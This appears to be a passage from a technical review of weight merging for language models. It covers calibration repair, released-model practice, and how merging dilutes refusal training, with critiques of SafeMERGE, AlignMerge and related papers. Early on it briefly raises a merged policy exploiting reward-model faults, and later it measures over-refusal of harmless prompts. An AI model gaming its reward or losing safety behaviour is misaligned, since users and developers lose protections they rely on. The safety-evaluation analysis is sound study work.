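Plain averaging shortens the task vectors, so the merged policy may not have moved far enough from the starting weights. A spherical merge might close part of the gap, but Rame and colleagues used only linear interpolation.

The language results are also limited evidence about conflicting goals, which the method is meant to handle. For everything except summaries, the reward models all judged whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in their architecture and training. Policies trained on such similar rewards should be easy to merge. The evaluation used the same reward models as training, with no human or independent judge, so it cannot detect a merged policy that exploits the faults of both reward models.

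A developer can match a user's priorities by setting the merging weights equal to them or by choosing the weights on held-out prompts. For image captioning, both methods came close to the best possible weights. The theory assumes that the user's real preference is a weighted sum of the rewards. That assumption fails for someone who wants the most helpful answers that meet a fixed standard of accuracy, but they can still try a range of merging weights and keep the most helpful model that meets the standard.

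A developer who already knows the desired balance between rewards and expects it to stay fixed should usually train on their weighted sum. That takes one run instead of two or more, and in these experiments it did about as well as merging or better. Merging is more useful when different users want different balances, or when nobody knows the right balance until people have tried the model.

### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

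Developers of assistants often have preference data for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which can conflict. They can mix the data and train one model, or train a model for each goal and merge the models. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of mixing data with twelve ways of merging, using ten preference datasets and two families of language model.

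They conclude that merging is generally better than data mixing. Their method, RESM, beat data mixing by 2% to 5% and earlier merging methods by 1% to 3%, which suggests that the earlier merging methods beat data mixing by only a point or two.

RESM breaks up each layer's task vector into directions ordered by size, using a technique called singular value decomposition. It keeps the largest directions, adjusts them so that different models' directions interfere less, and adds them to the original weights. Two rules set it apart from the method it builds on. One sets how strongly each model counts in each layer. The other sets how many of a layer's $d_l$ directions to keep:

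$$k_l = \lfloor d_l\,(0.2 + 0.6\,\Omega_l)\rfloor$$

Here $\Omega_l$ (unrelated to the angle in WARP) is the share of the layer's weights that changed by less than 0.1. The rule keeps 20% of the directions when every weight changed by at least 0.1 and 80% when none did.

The default threshold looks too high for this rule to have much effect. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, an optimiser such as Adam moves each weight by about $10^{-5}$ per step, so even 5,000 steps in one direction change it by only about 0.05. Unless Yang and colleagues rescale the changes first, nearly every layer will keep about 80% of its directions.

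The other rule may work, but its motivation is also doubtful. Yang and colleagues describe unusually large weight changes as accumulated noise from the preference labels, which merging should mask. But their formula counts only these changes and gives the model with the most of them the largest merging weight in each layer.

For most developers, a more useful finding is that the benefit of Yang and colleagues' noise filter grew with the number of models merged. They trained up to four models for each goal with different hyperparameters and merged 3, 6, 9 or 12 at once. They take the growing benefit as a sign that noise builds up. Plain averaging of reward models usually reduces noise, because errors that differ between models cancel out. The methods that RESM builds on add up the models' changes instead of averaging them, which probably explains the difference.

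### Interpolating towards the pre-trained model

WARP moves a policy back towards an SFT model that can already follow instructions. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, go back further, to the pre-trained model, and they do it to repair calibration. Their measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by the model's confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

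$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\big|$$

Group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $n$ answers. A model that is 90% confident in every answer and right 30% of the time has an error of 0.60.

They used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to compare released pre-trained models with their instruction-tuned versions, which had gone through all the later stages of training.

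| Model | Accuracy, pre-trained (%) | Accuracy, tuned (%) | ECE, pre-trained | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 11.2 | 14.2 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9 | 29.8 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.4 | 39.8 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4 | 47.8 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.7 | 28.1 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.1 | 32.8 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6 | 43.1 | 0.06 | 0.45 |

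Accuracy rose for three models and fell for four, but calibration got much worse for all seven. The tuned Gemma 3 4B was overconfident in every group, with an average confidence of about 94% and fewer than 30% of its answers right. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, tuning raised average confidence from around 40% to over 90%.

Interpolating between the pre-trained and tuned versions recovered much of the calibration and often raised accuracy as well. For Llama 3.1 8B on GPQA, a model with 70% of its weight on the tuned version reached 33.0% accuracy, compared with 31.5% for the pre-trained model and 29.1% for the tuned one. Its calibration error was 0.065, down from 0.320. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, a model with 90% of its weight on the tuned version reached 51.0% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.074, compared with 50.7% and 0.198 for the tuned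 model.

The accuracy gains on these two tests may be due to chance, but the calibration gains are too large for that. GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so the standard error of its accuracy scores is at least two points. Picking the best interpolation weight after seeing the scores also inflates the result a little.

Evidence from the larger Gemma 3 models is stronger. On MMLU-Pro, the best merges of the 12B and 27B models beat the tuned versions by more than four points. The pre-trained versions also beat the tuned ones, however, so the merges may have gained as little as 1.4 points over the pre-trained 12B model and 2.4 over the pre-trained 27B. The best weight was also more predictable for larger models, at 0.4 to 0.5 on MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Hu and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a default. Weights above 1, which push the model past its tuned version, ruined performance.

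Some of the gains carried over to other tasks. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of people's answers, the best merge scored 20.4, against 7.7 for the pre-trained model and 18.2 for the tuned one. Merging Gemma 3 12B also gave a better balance between usefulness and variety in its answers.

Merging in the pre-trained model makes the merged model follow instructions less well, because the pre-trained version never learned to. In the Gemma 3 experiments, instruction-following scores fell and toxicity rose as the pre-trained share increased. A small pre-trained share therefore seems wiser for a chat assistant than the suggested 50%. A developer who needs only better confidence estimates can rescale the model's output probabilities with a single temperature, which leaves its most likely answers unchanged.

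### Averaging in released models

Several developers have described merging in their released models, but they have published few measurements of what it contributes.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* covers post-training averaging in one sentence, without figures. Meta went through six rounds of post-training, each with new preference data, so it had many opportunities to merge. Meta also averaged checkpoints from the end of pre-training.

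*Gemma 2* (2024), by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, describes averaging models trained by running the whole pipeline with different hyperparameters, and cites Ramé and colleagues. It also mentions averaging "the models obtained after each phase", which could mean blending the SFT model with the final policy, as in WARP's interpolation step, or averaging several models within each phase. Its ablations cover distillation, attention, network depth and prompt formatting, but not merging.

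The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) covers a Polish language model whose developers merged three checkpoints from different phases of a single run of DPO-Positive, a variant of DPO that penalises drops in the preferred answer's probability. Equal weights consistently gave better results than more elaborate merging methods. In WARP, by contrast, averaging checkpoints from one run added nothing. The two cases used different training methods, and DPO's tendency to over-optimise late in a run may make earlier checkpoints more useful.

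Cohere's Command A report comes closest to an ablation of merging. To build the model's code specialist, Cohere trained several copies with different random seeds, merged the best two or three, and found the merged model a strictly better starting point for further training. Reinforcement learning was also more stable and gave better results when it started from a merge that included non-code specialists. After this training, Cohere merged the policy with the checkpoint it had started from, following WARP.

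*Command A* reports that merging copies of the multilingual specialist that were trained with different seeds helped slightly after supervised fine-tuning but not after preference training. That preference training used a fixed set of answers, whereas each of WARP's policies learned from its own answers. Copies that differ only in their seeds and learn from the same pairs may be too similar for merging to help.

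## What merging does to safety training

Safety training teaches a model behaviours such as refusing to help with a crime. It usually comes late in training and changes the weights only slightly. *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier findings that this small change steers harmful requests towards a refusal and leaves the processing of harmless ones almost unchanged. Merging can shrink the change, as it shrinks anything that only one of the merged models learned.

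### How averaging dilutes a trained behaviour

If $M$ models share the starting weights $\theta_0$ and have task vectors $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_M$, their average is

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\delta_i$$

Suppose safety training raised a weight by 0.08 in one model, and the same weight did not change in three other models. Averaging all four models raises it by only 0.02, a quarter of the original change.

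Averaging doesn't dilute safety training that all the copies share, because a change common to every copy survives in full. Most merges in preference training are of this kind. Dilution is a risk when a developer adds a specialist model that lacks the safety training, or moves a model back towards an earlier version. WARP's interpolation at $\eta=0.3$, for example, keeps only 30% of the merged policy's weight change from its starting model, including the part that produced any refusals learned in that round.

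Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, measured dilution directly. From each of three small Qwen 3.5 models, they fine-tuned separate experts for mathematics, code, instruction following, languages and safety, then merged each set of five. They trained each expert until its validation loss was lowest. The table shows the share of harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, that the merged models refused.

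| Merging method | 0.8 billion parameters (%) | 2 billion (%) | 4 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 7.0 | 12.5 | 25.5 |
| Greedy soup | 6.0 | 12.5 | 23.0 |
| Scaled task vectors | 9.0 | 30.0 | 42.0 |
| TIES | 20.0 | 36.0 | 53.5 |
| DARE with TIES | 19.0 | 37.5 | 53.5 |

TIES discards the smaller half of each model's changes. At each weight, it then averages only the models whose remaining changes point in the majority direction. If only the safety expert changed a weight substantially, the merged model keeps the whole change instead of a fifth of it. The greedy soup did no better than plain averaging, probably because Kozodoi and colleagues chose its models by accuracy without considering refusals, which can exclude the safety expert. They report no refusal rate for the safety expert alone, so the table gives a ranking of the methods but not how much refusal behavior each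 one lost.

Averaging two models' weights doesn't necessarily average their behaviour. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 3 1B to refuse harmful requests and another to grade how harmful a medical request is. The first copy refused 88.0% of adversarial prompts and the second 0.8%. Their plain average refused 81.1%, well above the midpoint of about 44%. Grading accuracy fell from 77.0% in the grading model to 12.7% in the average.

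The refusal copy had trained on far more data, and its task vector was four to five times as long in every layer. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained it on only 9,000 examples, its refusal rate was 77.0% alone and 58.8% after averaging. The behaviour with the larger weight change seems to dominate after averaging, so safety training is at risk when its change is small compared with those of the other merged models.

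### An unsafe ingredient

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024) by Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues made this problem widely known. They used several popular methods to merge safety-trained models with specialist models, and assessed the answers to a fixed set of harmful prompts with Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta. The merged models gained the specialists' skills but became less safe.

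This experiment merged a misaligned model with aligned ones, as Choudhary and colleagues correctly report and the work's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", suggests. Roy and colleagues later wrote, incorrectly, in their introduction that the merged models were misaligned even when each ingredient was safe. The difference matters because developers can find an unsafe ingredient by testing before they merge, but testing the ingredients would be of little use if safe ones regularly produced unsafe merges.

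Hammoud and colleagues repair safety by treating it as one more skill to preserve during merging. They generate synthetic examples of safe answers and of the specialist subjects, then choose the merging weights that do best on both. The method requires a new search for every merge and can protect only against the kinds of request that the synthetic data cover. Roy and colleagues tested it as a baseline on Llama 3 8B. It cut the share of toxic answers from 22.7% with plain averaging to 10.5%, and reasoning scores barely changed (78.4 against 78.0).

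### Merging only the layers that moved

Fine-tuning a safety-trained model can weaken its refusals even when the data is harmless. The simplest repair is to interpolate between the model's weights before and after fine-tuning. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that this reduces the damage and improves performance on the new task, with no extra safety data. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) similarly interpolates between the weight changes from specialist training and those from safety training. This made Llama 3 specialists in medicine and finance much safer, with little or no drop in their specialist scores.

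Interpolating every layer also weakens layers that did no harm. SafeMERGE, by Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, intervenes only where fine-tuning has left the directions of the original safety training. It works on low-rank adapters:

1. Fine-tune the chat model on the new task, which gives an update $\Delta W_f^i$ for each layer $i$.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy on a small public safety dataset, which gives $\Delta W_s^i$. Djuhera and colleagues tried between 100 and 2,500 examples. This copy can serve for later tasks too.
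3. Find the layer's safety directions from the difference between the chat model's weights and the pre-trained model's, $V^i = W^i_{\text{chat}} - W^i_{\text{pre}}$.
4. Project the task update onto them and compute the cosine similarity between the update and its projection:

$$\rho^i = \cos\!\big(\Delta W_f^i,\; C^i\,\Delta W_f^i\big), \qquad C^i = \frac{V^i (V^i)^\top}{\|V^i\|_F}$$

5. If $\rho^i$ is below a threshold $\tau$, replace the layer's update with $\alpha\,\Delta W_f^i + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_s^i$. Otherwise leave it alone.

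The best thresholds were between 0.65 and 0.75, depending on the model. The table shows the share of unsafe answers to DirectHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, after fine-tuning on school mathematics. The third column gives the results of adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data, and the fourth gives the results of merging every layer with the starting model.

| Model | Before fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | Safety examples added (%) | All layers merged (%) | SafeMERGE (%) |
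|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3 | 28.3 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 8.8 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 18.2 | 25.3 | 13.7 | 17.4 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.2 | 22.1 | 12.5 | 17.7 | 10.1 |

SafeMERGE raised mathematics accuracy for three of the four models and lowered it by at most 0.4 points for the other. Merging every layer lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 11.3 points. Three of the SafeMERGE models were safer than the chat models they started from, so the method can add to safety training as well as restore it. Adding safety examples to the fine-tuning data is a strong alternative that needs no merging, but it has to be done before the fine-tuning run.

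The direction of the update was much more informative than its size. When Djuhera and colleagues chose layers by the size of their update, Llama 3.1's mathematics accuracy fell from 78.2% to 42.1%, and 17.4% of its answers were still unsafe. But the cosine test ignores sign, so an update and its exact opposite get the same score. It can detect a layer leaving the safety directions but not one moving backwards along them. A developer still has to test whether the model refuses harmful requests. Djuhera and colleagues tested this only with direct requests, not with jailbreaks, and their tests of general ability contain few harmless requests that look dangerous.

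### Restricting the merge geometrically

AlignMerge, Roy and colleagues' method, builds the safety constraint into the merge. It starts from an instruction-tuned model $\theta_{\text{IT}}$ and looks for a displacement $\delta$ that minimises

$$\sum_k \lambda_k\,\|\delta-\delta_k\|_G^2 \;+\; \lambda_{\text{align}}\,\|P_A\,\delta\|_{F_A}^2 \;+\; \lambda_{\text{bud}}\Big[\max\{0,\;A_{\min}-A(\theta_{\text{IT}}+\delta)\}\Big]^2$$

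The first term keeps the merge close to the ingredients, with distance measured by the Fisher information matrix $G$, which records how strongly a small change in each direction alters the model's output probabilities. In the second term, $P_A$ selects the directions that matter most for answers to safety prompts, and $F_A$ penalizes movement along the most sensitive of them. The third term applies only if a safety score $A$ falls below a minimum. The score reflects how cleanly the model's internal representations separate safe from unsafe answers.

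Roy and colleagues merged the instruction-tuned model, a safety-trained model and one or more specialists. These are their results for Llama 3 8B.

| Model | Toxic answers (%) | Instruction following | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 18.4 | 78.2 | 73.5 |
| Safety-trained model | 6.1 | 74.6 | 69.2 |
| First specialist | 25.8 | 82.4 | 79.1 |
| Second specialist | 24.1 | 83.1 | 80.3 |
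| Plain average | 22.7 | 82.0 | 78.4 |
| SafeMERGE | 11.8 | 80.9 | 77.4 |
| AlignMerge | 8.3 | 82.0 | 79.6 |

Plain averaging did worse than the four ingredients' mean of 18.6%. AlignMerge came close to the safety-trained model while keeping nearly all of the specialists' ability. The averages were similar on four other model families, with 8.9% toxic answers for AlignMerge and 23.4% for plain averaging.

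The stated objective doesn't explain these results well. Every ingredient shares the same $G$, so $G$ cancels out of the first term's solution, and Roy and colleagues' derivation gives an ordinary weighted average. The second term penalises any movement away from $\theta_{\text{IT}}$ in the safety directions, including the movement that made the safety-trained model safer. For example, in a single direction where $G$ equals 1 and the penalty has strength 4, the merge keeps a fifth of the average movement, whichever ingredient it came from. That would pull the merged model towards the instruction-tuned model's 18.4%, not below it.

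The third term should not matter either. Roy and colleagues define the minimum as at most the instruction-tuned model's score of 0.62, and the merge scored 0.71 even without that term. Yet removing the term raised the toxic share from 8.3% to 13.9%. The experiments must differ from the written objective somewhere, perhaps by taking the minimum from the safety-trained model. The choice of $\lambda_k$, which gives better-aligned ingredients more weight, could also explain the result. Until someone separates these effects, SafeMERGE is easier to recommend, because its procedure is simpler and fits its results. SafeMERGE's row in the table may also be unreliable, since Roy and colleagues describe a version that replaces layers instead of blending them.

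### Merging with the pre-trained model

Interpolating an instruction-tuned model towards its pre-trained version repairs calibration, but the pre-trained version has had no safety training. Hu and colleagues therefore ran two safety tests on such merges of Gemma 3 12B and of Qwen2.5 7B. ToxiGen tests how a model handles hateful statements about minority groups, and a higher score is safer. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects such as biological weapons, so a lower score is safer.

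| Weight on the tuned model | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (pre-trained) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 100% (tuned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

With 10% of the weight on the pre-trained model, Gemma lost about two thirds of its ToxiGen gain from tuning, and Qwen lost all of its gain. Simple dilution would predict much smaller losses. Instruction following barely fell in the same Gemma merge, from 77.1% for the tuned model to 76.2%.

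Part of the drop in ToxiGen score may be an artefact. The usual ToxiGen task in the evaluation software that Hu and colleagues used asks the model whether a statement is hateful. A model that always gave the same answer would get a constant score, and Gemma scored exactly 43.2 at weights of 0%, 10%, 20% and 30%. These merges may have stopped answering the question sensibly, which is different from writing more hateful text.

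The WMDP scores varied by only a few points, as one would expect if the tuned model already had nearly all the knowledge. Still, every Gemma merge and most Qwen merges scored above both parents, by up to 1.7 points over the pre-trained model and 4.1 over the tuned one. Merging also raised accuracy on ordinary knowledge tests, so the WMDP gains are probably the same effect.

Hu and colleagues call the pre-trained model a "Safety Floor". They argue that because it is already public, any merge of it with its tuned version is "inherently at least as safe". The point about public availability has some merit, since a person who wants a model without safety training can already download one. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a merged model's score need not lie between those of its parents. Most of the Qwen merges scored below the pre-trained model on ToxiGen.

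A developer would also learn more by comparing the merge with the tuned model than with the pre-trained one. Pre-trained Gemma scored 19.4% on instruction following, so it is a poor assistant for any purpose, harmful or not. A merge that follows instructions almost as well as the tuned model would replace it, and users would lose whatever protection the merge had weakened. Neither test measures refusals, where that loss would matter most. Hu and colleagues advise thorough safety testing before anyone uses such a merge.

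### What to measure before releasing a merged model

The first test compares how often the merged model and the model it would replace refuse the same harmful requests. A refusal rate of 90% has a standard error of 1.5 points with 400 prompts, but a few dozen prompts are too few to detect a moderate loss. Testing only direct requests is not enough, because Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *When Skills Meet Safety* that good scores on fixed prompts did not predict resistance to deliberate attacks. They also found that merging in a mathematics model left two well-aligned models no less safe on fixed prompts but made a weakly aligned one less safe.

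Refusals of harmless requests need a separate test. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiment, the plain average refused 81.1% of adversarial prompts, up from 28.7% for the original Gemma model, but it also refused 19.0% of harmless prompts, up from 7.1%. The best prompts for this test are harmless ones that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix.

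A developer should run both tests on every ingredient before merging. If an ingredient already answers harmful requests, the developer can drop it or give it safety training. If all the ingredients pass but the merged model fails, the merge has diluted the safety training, and the developer can give the safety-trained model more weight or use a method like SafeMERGE. A greedy soup should include both refusal rates in its selection criteria.

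Ability scores belong next to the safety scores, because a merge that has collapsed into gibberish gives no harmful answers either.
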